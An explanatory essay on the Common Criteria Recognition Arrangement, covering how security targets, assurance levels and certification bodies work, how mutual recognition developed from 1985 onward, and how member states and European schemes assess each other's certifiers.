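# The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and the limits of mutual recognition of security certifications

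## What a security certificate says and what it means to recognize one

Under the non-binding Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which dates from 1998, a group of states plan to accept each other's security certificates for information technology products. A company whose firewall has passed an examination in one member country should not have to pay for a second examination in another. The arrangement is one limited answer to the more general question of when a state may rely on another state's word that something is secure.

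Few buyers can check a product's security themselves. A ministry that wants a firewall can read the maker's brochure, but it usually lacks the people, documents and time to take the product apart. The states in the arrangement therefore share a method for having someone else examine it, the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. The general model in Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) separates two questions about a product's security measures. The first is whether they are sufficient, meaning that they would stop the threats if they worked as described. The second is whether they are correct, meaning that they do work as described. An evaluation addresses sufficiency first and then correctness.

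### From developer to certificate

Suppose a Swedish company wants to sell its firewall to a ministry in Cyprus. Under the Common Criteria, the company starts by writing a security target, a document that sets out what it claims the product protects, against what, and under which assumptions. The document lists the assets, here the files on the ministry's internal servers, and the threats, such as an outsider on the internet who tries to reach those servers. It then divides the work of stopping the threats between the firewall and its surroundings. The firewall must block all traffic that its rules do not allow and log what it blocks. The surroundings must include a locked room, trained administrators and perhaps a separate server that keeps the logs safe.

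To specify what the firewall itself must do, the company picks security functional requirements from a catalogue of standard phrases. This shared wording lets a reader compare two firewalls whose makers would otherwise describe the same feature differently.

Evaluators do not test the part of a product's security that depends on its surroundings. They treat the assumptions about those surroundings as true. One example in the standard is an assumption that users will not write down their passwords. Another is a requirement that administrators not behave maliciously, for which the standard suggests that the buyer write penalties into employment contracts. A company may not assume anything about the behavior of the firewall itself, and evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product. But the company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as part of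 the firewall. It can exclude the remote-management software, for example, and the evaluators will then not evaluate that software. Components from other suppliers are also excluded if the evidence for evaluating them is unavailable, and an assumption is added that they work as intended.

In a 1998 brochure, the Common Criteria Project, the seven government agencies that sponsored the early standard, described the security target as the basis for an agreement between developers, consumers, evaluators and authorities about what security a product offers. The Cypriot ministry had no part in drafting the Swedish company's security target. A protection profile, which is a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products such as firewalls, partly fixes this, because user communities as well as developers can write one. If the company claims conformity with a profile that the ministry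 knows, the ministry can be more confident that the security target addresses the ministry's problem and not a smaller one that the product happens to solve.

Next the company hires a laboratory. The evaluation methodology that accompanies the Common Criteria distinguishes four roles: the sponsor, who requests the evaluation and makes the contracts; the developer; the evaluator; and the evaluation authority. To prevent undue influence, different organizations must fill these roles, except that the developer may act as its own sponsor. Developers normally do, so the company usually pays the laboratory that judges its product. The ministry in Cyprus pays the laboratory only indirectly, through the price of the firewall. Most laboratories are commercial firms licensed by the national authority, so they have reason to keep both their customers and their license. Before the main contract, the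 laboratory typically carries out a feasibility analysis to estimate how likely the product is to pass, so a product with no chance of passing may never enter the process.

The laboratory's evaluators begin with the security target. If it is complete and consistent, and its measures would counter the threats it lists, they move on to the firewall. They read the design documents, repeat some of the developer's tests, devise their own, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. When something is unclear or wrong, they send an observation report to the people concerned. They give a separate verdict on each requirement and record the results in an evaluation technical report. The overall result is a pass or a fail, and the product passes only if it meets every requirement on the list.

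The evaluation methodology uses "check" for a simple comparison that requires no expertise and "examine" for an analysis that requires expert judgment. Two competent laboratories should agree on what they check, but they may differ on what they examine, particularly in the search for vulnerabilities, where a better laboratory may find one that a weaker laboratory misses.

The fourth role, the evaluation authority, exists partly for this reason. It is the certification body, which runs a country's evaluation scheme. In Sweden it belongs to the Defence Materiel Administration. Its staff monitor the laboratory's work, confirm or reject the overall verdict, and publish a certification report and a certificate. The firewall then appears in the official online catalogue, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2026), where it stays for five years unless the certification body extends the certificate.

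The shared standard sets no requirements for national schemes, and it does not cover the certification process or how to assess evaluators' competence. The methodology requires evaluators to demonstrate their technical competence to the authority, but each authority decides the detailed criteria. Two countries can therefore follow the same text and produce certificates of unequal worth. A state that wants to rely on a foreign certificate has to trust the laboratory and certification body that produced it, and the shared standard alone gives it no grounds for that trust.

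According to the Common Criteria, the ministry should also check whether the security problem in the security target matches its own, whether its premises and staff satisfy the assumptions, and whether its technicians have followed the developer's instructions for installing and running the firewall. If any of these checks fails, the ministry cannot rely on the assurance. Evaluators may have examined only part of a product in the catalogue, and only the security target shows which part. According to the standard, users will probably discover unknown errors once a product is in operation. If the company then repairs the firewall, the old result may no longer hold, because the evaluators did not examine the repaired version. An administrator who installs the patch is probably safer, but strictly speaking the certificate does not cover the patched firewall until someone evaluates the change.

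### Seven depths of checking

Besides the functional requirements, a security target contains assurance requirements, which concern the checking and not the product. They settle which documents the developer must hand over and what the evaluators must do with them. Companies seldom assemble these one by one. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) contains seven ready-made packages, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), and each includes more than the one below it:

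- EAL1, functionally tested. The laboratory can do the work cheaply and without the developer's help. It tests the product against its documentation and searches public sources for known weaknesses.
- EAL2, structurally tested. The developer supplies basic design information and its own test results, with no more effort than good commercial practice would involve anyway.
- EAL3, methodically tested and checked. Evaluators look for the first time at how the developer protects the product from tampering during development.
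- EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed. Evaluators now see source code. This is the highest level that a maker can probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line.
- EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested. The developer describes the design in a notation with restricted grammar and defined meanings, and has probably aimed for this level from the start.
- EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested. The developer adds a mathematical model of selected security policies. The level is for high-risk situations in which the value of the assets justifies the cost.
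- EAL7, formally verified design and tested. This is practical only for products with a very narrow job.

The wording for EAL5 follows the newest edition of the same text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which corrected a garbled heading from 2022. Two of the 36 boundary-protection products in the Common Criteria catalogue of February 2026 had reached EAL7. Both are data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

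An outsider can learn little from the names of the Common Criteria packages, and the differences are easier to see in what a laboratory receives and does. The table shows four of the areas in which the packages differ.

| | EAL2 | EAL4 | EAL6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Security architecture, specification of the security-enforcing functions, basic design | Complete functional specification, modular design | Complete semi-formal specification and design, formal model of selected security policies |
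| Source code | None | Developer provides the code of all security functions; evaluators study a subset | Developer also maps all of that code to the design |
| Development site | No requirement | Developer identifies its security measures (a requirement from EAL3 upward) | Developer also shows that the measures are sufficient |
| Vulnerability testing | Against attackers with basic attack potential | Against enhanced-basic attack potential | Against high attack potential |

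The first and second columns differ greatly. At EAL2 the evaluators work from descriptions and the finished product. They do not read the code and are not required to ask who could have altered the product before delivery. A skilled tester may still find serious flaws this way, but could easily miss a flaw that shows only in the code or a back door planted by an employee. The difference matters in practice because in 2014 the members of the arrangement cut general recognition from EAL4 to EAL2.

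A company may add checks to a package or replace a check with a stricter one of the same kind. The catalogue usually marks a product evaluated this way with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". A company may not leave out some of a package's checks and still claim the package.

### Features, depth and attackers

Buyers and sellers often treat the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) as a score for how secure a product is. This conflates what the product does, how deeply evaluators checked it, and how strong an attacker it had to withstand in testing.

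A higher assurance level means that evaluators examined a product more closely, not that it has more features. A data diode certified at EAL7 does one thing, which evaluators have examined very closely. Oracle's AI Database 26ai, which the Swedish body certified in December 2025 at EAL2 with an addition, does vastly more but was examined much less closely. The level also doesn't show which of a product's features evaluators examined. If the Swedish company's security target covers traffic filtering but omits the firewall's encrypted remote access, the firewall can earn EAL4 without anyone having examined the remote access.

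Depth and attacker strength are harder to keep apart, since each package includes a setting for both. Evaluators express attacker strength as attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge and equipment that an attack needs. The two do not rise in step. EAL3 involves deeper checks than EAL2 against the same basic attacker, and EAL7 goes deeper than EAL6 against the same high one. Because of the plus sign they can also come apart inside one level. Three entries in the Common Criteria catalogue show how far:

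- Fortinet's firewall software FortiOS 7.0.7 is at EAL4+. Its plus refers to the maker's procedures for dealing with flaws, and the attacker in the tests had the enhanced-basic potential that comes with EAL4.
- The German firewall genuscreen 8.0 is also at EAL4+, but its evaluators used the vulnerability analysis from EAL5, which assumes an attacker of moderate potential.
- Waterfall's WF-600, a one-way security gateway, is at EAL4+ as well, with the vulnerability analysis from EAL6 and an attacker of high potential.

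A purchasing officer who compares only the labels will treat two certificates with the same number and a plus sign as equal, even if the plus signs stand for different added components. For a ministry worried about foreign intelligence services, which components were added may matter more than the number.

### What recognition commits a state to

A state that recognizes a certificate accepts that another state's laboratory and certification body did their work professionally, and gives the certificate the same weight as one of its own. States can do this without issuing certificates themselves. Cyprus, represented by its Digital Security Authority, joined the arrangement in July 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts certificates from abroad but issues none under the arrangement. If a Cypriot tender asks for a certified firewall, a Swedish certificate can meet that requirement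 without the evaluation being repeated in Cyprus.

The Cypriot authority has accepted a claim about how other people examined the firewall. It has not examined the firewall, has no opinion on whether it is a good one, and gives no warranty. A pass means that the evaluators found the listed requirements met, which makes exploitable flaws less likely but does not rule them out. Because the arrangement is non-binding, the ministry has no claim against Sweden if an attacker gets through. The ministry may also recognize the certificate in full and still reject the firewall because of its price or supplier, or because the ministry's building lacks the locked room described in the security target. According to the Common Criteria, the decision to use a product in a particular place rests on "many security issues including the evaluation findings".

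States also make exceptions to recognition. Recognition agreements usually settle who manages them, how national certification bodies monitor one another, which assurance levels and kinds of product they cover, and when a state may decline to recognize a certificate. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets out its reservations in *International recognition of IT security certificates*. It limits recognition when this would conflict with an overriding public interest, above all national security. German rules also take precedence on the choice of cryptographic algorithms and on test results about their strength and implementation. If the Swedish firewall encrypts traffic, Germany could therefore recognize its certificate for most purposes but still apply German rules to the encryption.

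Members recognize a certificate that claims EAL3 or higher only as EAL2, unless it rests on a collaborative protection profile, which states, laboratories and vendors write together. The Swedish company may have paid for EAL4, and its evaluators may have read the source code, but Cyprus has agreed to recognize only the part of the work that EAL2 covers. Cypriot officials can still read the Swedish report and draw their own conclusions.

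The catalogue contains what looks like a consequence of the limits on recognition. Waterfall obtained a Dutch certificate for revision F of its WF-600 gateway in May 2025 and a Singaporean certificate for version F, apparently the same device, ten weeks later. Both are at EAL4+ with the strongest attacker setting. The company had done much the same with an earlier model in 2023. A customer or regulator may simply have wanted a local certificate. Recognition is supposed to save the expense of a second evaluation, but here the arrangement obliged neither country to credit the other's work above EAL2.

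Artificial intelligence raises the same question about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model. A state that joins an international agreement on AI may restrict its own developers, or share something of value, and then see a rival steal the weights from a poorly secured company in another member country. Before signing, it may want assurance about the security of developers abroad, perhaps measured against a scale like the research organization RAND's five Security Levels, but it often won't be able to inspect them itself. Common Criteria certificates for the equipment in those companies' data centers would provide only part of that assurance. The firewall's evaluators took as given the security target's assumptions that administrators were honest and the room was locked. For model weights, the honesty of the staff and the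 locks on the doors are much of what a state considering the agreement would want someone to examine.

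## How states came to accept each other's evaluations, 1985 to 2000

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published the final edition of its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. For several years it had no real rival abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the criteria, and an NSA center evaluated the products itself. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes this as a shift in US strategy from funding research and system development towards evaluating commercial products.

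The Orange Book had six passing ratings, from C1 at the bottom to A1 at the top, and a D for products that earned none of them. Each rating specified both the security features a product needed and how thoroughly evaluators had to check it. A company that wanted a more careful examination therefore had to add more features, whether or not its customers needed them.

European governments wrote their own criteria, and several rejected this bundling. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares the results. West German officials graded features and depth of checking separately. British officials initially proposed a language in which a maker could state what its product did, instead of fixed sets of features. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK then agreed on the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published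 in 1991. Its levels, E0 to E6, covered only the depth of checking. The maker described the features in a security target, and commercial laboratories evaluated the product. The Swedish firewall company's freedom to decide what counts as its product goes back to the decision to let makers write the security target.

The National Research Council pointed out that fixed bundles of security features help inexperienced buyers, because experts have already decided which features belong together. Under looser rules, a company could earn a rating for a combination that makes little sense, such as elaborate access controls with no log of who used them. But a maker got no credit for features outside the bundle, and the Orange Book's bundles suited military secrets better than commercial data, so they were of little use to a bank that worried more about false entries than about leaks.

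Canada published its own criteria, the CTCPEC, in early 1993. A draft of new US Federal Criteria appeared at about the same time, and both documents combined the American and European approaches.

Buyers now had to work out what a rating under one set of criteria was worth under another. Richard Smith, in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, drew up a rough table of equivalents, which includes the later Common Criteria levels:

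| Orange Book | ITSEC | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| D | E0 | none |
| none | none | EAL1 |
| C1 | E1 | EAL2 |
| C2 | E2 | EAL3 |
| B1 | E3 | EAL4 |
| B2 | E4 | EAL5 |
| B3 | E5 | EAL6 |
| A1 | E6 | EAL7 |

Smith warned that even experts disagreed about such mappings. A November 1998 bulletin on the Common Criteria Project matched EAL2 through EAL7 with C2 through A1, which seems to put C2, the usual commercial rating, one step lower than in Smith's table. The bulletin also advised readers to use the comparison with caution. Purchasing officers had little chance of resolving such differences themselves.

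### What a second evaluation cost

Computer makers sold the same products in many countries, and they complained early. Their European trade association, ECMA, wrote in *Secure Information Processing versus the Concept of Product Evaluation* (1993) that makers did not know which criteria to build for, or whether customers elsewhere would accept the result. It cited reports that an evaluation cost 10 to 40% of a product's development cost, or millions of dollars each time. ECMA had an interest in high figures, but Smith gives estimates of the same order. One vendor put the cost of a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s at $2.5 million, and the usual estimate for a roughly comparable ITSEC or Common Criteria evaluation was $1 million.

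Microsoft paid for two evaluations of Windows NT version 3 because procurement rules in different countries favored different criteria. The product received a C2 rating under the Orange Book in 1995 and an E3 rating under ITSEC in 1996. In Smith's table, E3 is one step above C2, at the level of B1. The same product could get the higher rating under ITSEC because the Orange Book required additional features at B1, whereas ITSEC evaluators judged only the features that the maker claimed.

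The savings from recognition are harder to estimate. Smith counted 242 evaluations between 1984 and 1999 in the official American, British and Australian lists. From 1987 on, 38% of those completed in an average year were repeats. But many products were evaluated again only because a new version had come out. Digital Equipment Corporation had three versions of one operating system evaluated between 1994 and 1996, and no international agreement would have made those repeats unnecessary. According to Smith, local procurement rules forced a repeat only "occasionally". However, the lists do not show which products were kept out of a market by the price of a second evaluation.

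The manufacturers wanted recognition, but they also proposed to evaluate their own products against clear criteria, with outsiders auditing the paperwork from time to time. They dismissed the certification of a laboratory's results as "checkers checking on the checkers". The governments kept both the laboratories and the certification bodies. It is hard to see how recognition between states could have worked without them, since a foreign government has even less reason than a domestic one to take a manufacturer's word about its own product.

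### The signing in October 1998

In June 1993 the seven agencies responsible for the North American and European criteria began to merge them. They kept the security target from ITSEC and added the protection profile, which brought back some of the advantages of bundling. Version 1.0 of the Common Criteria came out in January 1996. After trial evaluations and public comment, the agencies finished version 2.0 in the spring of 1998, and it became an international standard in 1999.

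States began to accept foreign results before the merger was complete, but only where little was at stake or the criteria were already the same. In April 1996 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended C2 as an acceptable minimum for low-threat environments and acknowledged that the Canadian and European criteria contained similar requirements. Although it conceded that full equivalence was not easy to establish, it was willing to recommend low-assurance products evaluated under any of the three sets of criteria. In Europe, an agreement on mutual recognition of ITSEC certificates took effect in March 1998. BSI lists eleven signatories, including Germany, France, the UK and the Netherlands.

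On 5 October 1998, at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, officials from Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US signed the first arrangement based on the Common Criteria. The text ran to 44 pages, according to Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998). Robert Mallett, the US deputy commerce secretary, said that companies would no longer have to get a system evaluated "in one country after another". Oracle's database Oracle7, the first commercial product certified under the Common Criteria, was already an example. A British laboratory had evaluated it, and the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command and the British and Australian militaries were using it.

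The Netherlands did not sign the 1998 arrangement, although its security agency had helped write both ITSEC and the Common Criteria. Gene Troy of NIST, one of the two agencies that signed for the United States, explained in *Common Criteria News* that the Dutch had "temporarily abstained" because their evaluation program was not yet in place. Route Fifty adds that the Netherlands intended to join once it had the laboratories to carry out evaluations properly. The arrangement was in effect an exchange between states that could all offer evaluations. Other states could apply, but had to show that they met the technical and procedural conditions for running their own program.

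Not everything went as the signatories expected. Michael Jacobs, an NSA deputy director, predicted that FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, would merge into the Common Criteria, but it never did, and the United States and Canada still run a separate program for such modules. Makers were also slow to switch. Smith found that Common Criteria evaluations made up less than a fifth of those completed in 1999, while ITSEC accounted for 70%. Renewing an ITSEC rating was usually cheaper than starting again under new criteria.

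Makers also shopped around for laboratories. In late 1999, American laboratories' initial estimates for a Common Criteria evaluation were two to three times as high as British ones, and the gap narrowed only after long negotiations. American companies had already taken much of their business abroad, and less than a quarter of all evaluations since 1996 had taken place in the United States. Smith expected prices to converge because every laboratory had to follow the same methodology. Recognition makes this competition possible, which benefits makers. But a laboratory can also charge less because it examines products less thoroughly, and a buyer cannot tell that from the certificate. Members assess each other's certification bodies partly to guard against this.

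### Members that only accept certificates

Australia and New Zealand joined the original five states soon after the signing. Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain signed at a ceremony in Baltimore on 23 May 2000, bringing the total to thirteen (NSA, *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations*, 2000).

The states signed a new text whose membership rules let so many join at once. The Common Criteria (2000) arrangement distinguished members that authorize certificates from members that, like Cyprus today, only consume them. A consuming member needs only an interest in using certified products, so a lack of evaluation capability no longer kept the Netherlands out, as it had in 1998. The Netherlands later built its own scheme and was issuing certificates by 2012.

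Both kinds of member had something to gain. A state without laboratories could ask for certified products in its tenders without spending years building a program. Each additional consumer state enlarged the market in which a single certificate was accepted, which benefited manufacturers and the states where their products were evaluated.

The 2000 arrangement covered the assurance requirements of EAL1 through EAL4. Its text gives no reason for this limit, but the market at the time suggests one. Most evaluations in Smith's survey had reached the equivalent of EAL3 or EAL4, and almost every system that went higher was a special-purpose product for the military or the intelligence services. A limit at EAL4 therefore covered nearly everything sold on the open market and excluded the equipment for which states were least likely to trust a foreign laboratory. The preamble says that some sensitive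 government systems would probably fall under separate agreements between particular states. The members could extend the scope later, but they reduced it in 2014.

### What a member commits to

The members wrote the arrangement as a statement of intentions. They "plan to" recognize certificates, "should" publish the products certified elsewhere and "will endeavour" to resolve problems. The version now in force dates from 8 September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. That version changed what members recognize but kept the provisions on legal effect, exceptions, entry, disputes and exit under the same article numbers.

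Under Article 18, the arrangement is not binding in national, international or European Community law. The members also state that they will not try to enforce it in any court, and it gives outsiders no rights. If a Cypriot ministry ignored the Swedish company's certificate, neither Sweden nor the company could use the arrangement to force the ministry to accept it.

Under Article 3, a member may decline a certificate from the start if recognition would conflict with national, international or European law. It may also decline one if the product is meant to protect classified information, but then "in respect of that application only". Cyprus could reject the firewall for a network that carries state secrets, but would still be expected to recognize the same certificate in a tender for the tax office. The members kept the right to decide for themselves where a mistake would hurt them most,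 and they probably would not have signed otherwise.

Under Article 9, a new member needs the unanimous consent of existing members. A state that wants to issue certificates also needs their unanimous consent for its certification body, and the procedure includes a shadow certification. Consuming members take part in these decisions, so any one of several dozen states, including those that have never evaluated a product, can keep out an applicant. The 2000 text also required unanimity for changes to the terms, so the reduction in 2014 needed every member's agreement.

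Under Article 11, members that disagree about a certificate are to negotiate first and then go to the Management Committee, on which all members sit. The committee documents its findings but cannot impose a solution. If talks fail, a member may stop recognizing the certificates in question and notify the committee. To leave the arrangement, a member notifies the others in writing under Article 16, which requires neither reasons nor a waiting period. A member can also withdraw only its certification body and remain as a consumer of certificates.

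No court enforces the arrangement and members can leave easily, so they keep their commitments mostly out of self-interest. An issuing state that refuses foreign certificates without good reason must expect others to refuse its own, and its laboratories would then lose customers. A consuming state does not face this threat because it issues no certificates. But if it refuses foreign ones, it has to do without evaluated products or find someone else to evaluate them, so it has little to gain from refusing.

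### Why certification bodies need a government behind them

In 2000 the members accepted, in the preamble of the Common Criteria text, that non-governmental bodies could do trustworthy certification work and that the arrangement should provide for them. Only the decision to recognize a foreign certificate had to remain with governments, so only government organizations could be members. The Management Committee later dealt with the matter in more detail, and Common Criteria refers states that want to issue certificates to a 2006 procedure on commercial certification bodies and on countries with more than one body. A private organization can now certify products only under a government's authority.

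Laboratories compete for the business of the makers whose products they judge, as the price gap between Britain and the United States showed. This gives them an incentive to be lenient, which the certification body is there to counter. Without this rule, the certification body could also compete for makers' fees and would then have the same incentive, and makers could choose the most lenient combination of laboratory and certification body. The 2000 text already called for permanent staff free from the influence of anyone with a commercial interest in the result.

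Accountability between states is probably another reason. Since no member can sue another, a state that doubts a foreign certificate can only raise the matter with the government responsible for it. That government must be able to obtain the files and correct its certification body, and if necessary withdraw it. It might be unable to do any of this if the body were a company that answered only to its shareholders.

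Some conflicts of interest remain despite government backing. A state may want its own industry's products to pass evaluation, or want its laboratories to attract foreign customers. But the other members at least know the government and will have to deal with it again.

### Who belongs, and who stopped issuing

The arrangement has grown from five members to 36, and most of the recent growth has come from states that only accept certificates.

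| | Members | Authorizing | Consuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| May 2000 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| September 2014 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| August 2026 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

The split for 2000 assumes that all six newcomers joined as consumers, which fits Smith's survey, since it lists none of them as a place where evaluations were carried out. Common Criteria's *History* gives 16 issuing and 10 consuming members for about 2012. India then moved from consuming to issuing, which produces the figures for 2014. The most recent line follows the Common Criteria Project's member list and may already be out of date, because a signing ceremony for new members was scheduled for 29 September 2026 in Rome, according to the International Common Criteria Conference's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*.

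Between 2014 and 2026 the number of consuming members doubled, while the number of issuing members rose by only one. That small net increase reflects both gains and losses. Singapore began issuing in 2019, and Poland and Qatar followed in 2023. Poland had joined as a consumer a little over four years earlier, so some states consume certificates before they set up their own scheme. Two of the early issuing members became consumers instead. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, stopped issuing in October 2021, saying that consuming status better reflected the effort it was putting in.

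The UK's withdrawal was the more striking of the two because the country had been at the center of the evaluation business in the 1990s. Its laboratories were cheaper than American ones, and its government, unlike the American one, enforced its own rules on buying evaluated products. On 1 October 2019, its National Cyber Security Centre announced in Common Criteria's *News and Events* that it had stopped issuing certificates under the arrangement. The Centre said that security depends on product development, system architecture, awareness of threats and quick responses to them, and that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant within that mix. It also said that British buyers and developers had limited demand for certification. For these reasons, it considered a national scheme "no longer an appropriate use of its resources".

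The two reasons are hard to separate. British demand had been high when the government insisted on evaluated products, so demand may have been weak in 2019 partly because the government had stopped insisting on them. The UK lost little as a buyer, because it remained a consuming member and continued to recognize certificates from abroad. It also promised to keep helping write collaborative protection profiles. Any issuing state can do the same and leave the others to pay for supervising laboratories, as long as enough of them are willing.

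## How states check each other's certification bodies

When Cyprus recognizes a Swedish certificate, it relies on other countries' judgment of Sweden's certification body. Cyprus is a consuming member with little experience of supervising laboratories, so its officials would struggle to tell whether Swedish officials do it well. Other issuing members assess the body on everyone's behalf by sending a few of their own certifiers to read its files and question its staff.

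A certification body that wants to join the arrangement goes through a shadow certification, in which foreign experts observe its work on a real case. Once it is a member, it can expect a voluntary periodic assessment about every five years.

### Admitting a new certification body

If Cyprus, a consuming member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, decided to issue certificates too, Common Criteria would refer it to a 2006 procedure that sets time criteria for the change. Its new certification body would then follow the steps in the Arrangement's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020).

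A certification body seeking recognition first applies in writing to the chair of the Management Committee and promises to pay all the visiting team's costs, even if the application fails. It also supplies documents in English, including its quality manual, the legal basis of its authority, its policy for licensing laboratories and its rules for protecting commercial secrets. It must explain which national laws affect certification and declare that no existing or imminent law gives it, or the products it certifies, an unfair advantage. The declaration is presumably aimed at states that might use a scheme to favor their own manufacturers.

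The team has at least two experts from at least two other issuing members, and each expert must have worked as a certifier for at least two years. Any member may ask to send observers, who see the same documents and can join the same meetings but do not have to help write the report. Cyprus could already observe the assessment of another country, though it probably could not supply an expert.

The experts start reading about four weeks before the visit, working through a checklist of 28 items and marking each one yes, no or inconclusive. The items include whether the body stores its records for at least five years and whether it has a procedure for withdrawing certificates. If the applicant is already accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products, the experts may reuse the results of that accreditation.

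The applicant nominates at least two evaluations for review. They need not be finished, but the laboratory must have analyzed most of the evidence, and the certifiers must have left records of substantial work. The procedure is unclear about how many of these evaluations the experts must review. The overview mentions at least two, but under the detailed instructions the experts select one and turn to the others only if the first leaves gaps. The applicant can also submit two evaluations it finished in the preceding twelve months. If the experts have time to review these and find them in order, the evaluated products can receive recognized certificates as well.

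The experts then spend up to two weeks at the certification body. They may read everything its certifiers used to supervise the evaluation: the laboratory's work plan, the security target, the evaluation technical report, the observation reports, the certifiers' comments, meeting minutes and internal technical notes. If the laboratory had reported that a firewall's design document didn't explain clearly how the firewall handles malformed traffic, for example, the experts could read the developer's answer and judge whether the certifier was right to accept it. They also interview the certifiers, ask how the body settles contentious points, and sit in on any meetings between certifiers and evaluators held during the visit.

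The experts do not examine the laboratory in the same way. Under the procedure, they "should not independently review the work of the evaluation facility", because the laboratory's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is supposed to cover this. A laboratory may refuse to let the experts in, in which case the certification body tries to hold the meeting on its own premises. To show that a laboratory is competent, the certification body only has to describe how it determines competence. The experts do judge whether the laboratory's reports are good enough for a certifier to tell if the evaluators followed the method. But if the evaluators had overlooked a flaw in the firewall and written a thorough report on everything else, the experts would probably not notice.

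In the last days of the visit, the experts write their report and try to agree with the body on a list of shortcomings and how to fix them. They record any disagreement, including any among themselves. Their verdict is "compliant", "conditionally compliant" or "non-compliant". A body that has to make corrections gets 30 days to propose them and six months to carry them out. The Executive Subcommittee, which coordinates the process, reviews the report. The Management Committee then has 75 days to vote and must be unanimous to admit the body.

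The experts' report circulates within these two committees, and the procedure doesn't provide for publishing it, even in edited form, so a buyer learns only whether the body was accepted. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since an evaluation technical report can describe weaknesses in a product that people are using. The applicant arranges non-disclosure agreements with the experts before the visit and may give them an edited copy of a document that it cannot share in full.

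### Reassessing an established body

Annex D of the arrangement covers checks on certification bodies that already belong to it. About every five years, two experts from other issuing members review at least two of a body's product certifications, much as they would for an applicant. If they find shortcomings, the body has six months to correct them.

The assessed state has far more control over its assessment than an applicant does. The assessment cannot start without the state's consent, and the state can object to the choice of experts. It can also withdraw its consent after the assessment has begun, so it could end the visit to avoid difficult questions.

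Governments have a defensible reason for wanting the right to refuse or break off an assessment. Some certification bodies belong to defense or security agencies, as Sweden's does, and their governments want to be able to stop foreign assessors from reading further. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement procedure for applicants already allows for security rules that keep some visitors out of the area where the body works. Unfortunately, the same right also protects a body that only wants to hide poor work. The other members can respond only indirectly. They will know that a state has refused or broken off an assessment, and if talks fail, each can stop recognizing the certificates it doubts.

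### Stricter checks in Europe

European states use two further systems of checks, mainly because they recognize evaluations above the worldwide arrangement's limit. The older system is part of the SOG-IS agreement between European governments, and the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) contains its rules. The newer one is part of the EUCC, the EU certification scheme that the European Commission established by regulation in 2024.

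| | CCRA | SOG-IS | EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which established bodies undergo assessment | Those whose governments consent | Those whose governments consent | All that certify at assurance level "high" |
| Interval | About five years | No more than five years, as a goal | No more than five years |
| Laboratories | Applicants' laboratories get no independent review | Experts may audit them for technical domains | Experts must assess them for technical domains |
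| Who sees the report | For applicants, the members' committees | The members' committee | The public, without sensitive details |

A state can also refuse a periodic assessment under SOG-IS, or end it early. But a body has to show much more before the members recognize its high-assurance certificates. It must have belonged to the arrangement at the ordinary level, up to EAL4, for more than a year and have issued at least three recognized certificates. It then applies for specific technical domains, which are classes of product, such as smart cards, that have agreed attack methods. The members' committee may send experts to the laboratories as well as to the certification body. It may also choose a product itself and have the applicant search it for weaknesses using the agreed attack methods, while experts from other members assess the work.

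This last test, when the committee uses it, makes up for many of the weaknesses of an ordinary shadow certification. The applicant cannot offer its best case, because the committee picks the product. A laboratory that does not know how to attack a smart card is also unlikely to pass on paperwork alone.

After a bad periodic assessment, the committee can also restrict recognition of a body's certificates to a lower assurance level or to fewer technical domains, or provisionally withdraw the body's status for high-assurance work. If the body does not fix its shortcomings within six months, the committee can make the withdrawal permanent. Admitting a body is harder than demoting one, at least on paper. Admission requires a unanimous vote, and the members count a vote as unanimous only if nobody abstains, so a single abstention can block a new body. The agreement does not require unanimity to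 withdraw a body's status, so two thirds of the whole membership could apparently do it in a second ballot.

The SOG-IS members that have their own certification expertise share the costs of periodic assessments, but an applicant pays for the visiting team if the visiting states ask it to. Only employees of the participating agencies and other officials who need to know the contents of protected documents may have access to them. The members may not use contractors for the assessments, so the people who assess a certification body work for governments that will have to rely on it.

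The EUCC removes the need for consent. According to the regulation on the legal website Lexaris, every certification body that issues certificates at assurance level "high" must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. "High" starts at the level of vulnerability testing included in EAL4. The regulation relies on accreditation for bodies that certify only at "substantial", the level below, so a body that issues certificates only at EAL2, the worldwide arrangement's general limit, does not have to undergo peer assessment.

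At least two experts carry out the assessment, and they must come from certification bodies in different member states. If the assessment covers a technical domain, those bodies must be authorized in that domain. The assessed body can challenge the choice of experts only in justified cases. It submits the list of candidate products, as an applicant does under the worldwide arrangement, and the experts analyze at least two evaluations at "high". For a technical domain, they also visit the laboratories and interview the evaluators about attack methods.

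The experts' final report must include the body's comments and promises, and the experts' opinion on whether the promises are sufficient. The report goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, in which the national authorities sit. The group may issue a positive opinion, or a negative one if the body has not dealt with its shortcomings in time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the opinion and the report without sensitive, personal or proprietary information, so a buyer should be able to find out that a body left a serious problem unsolved.

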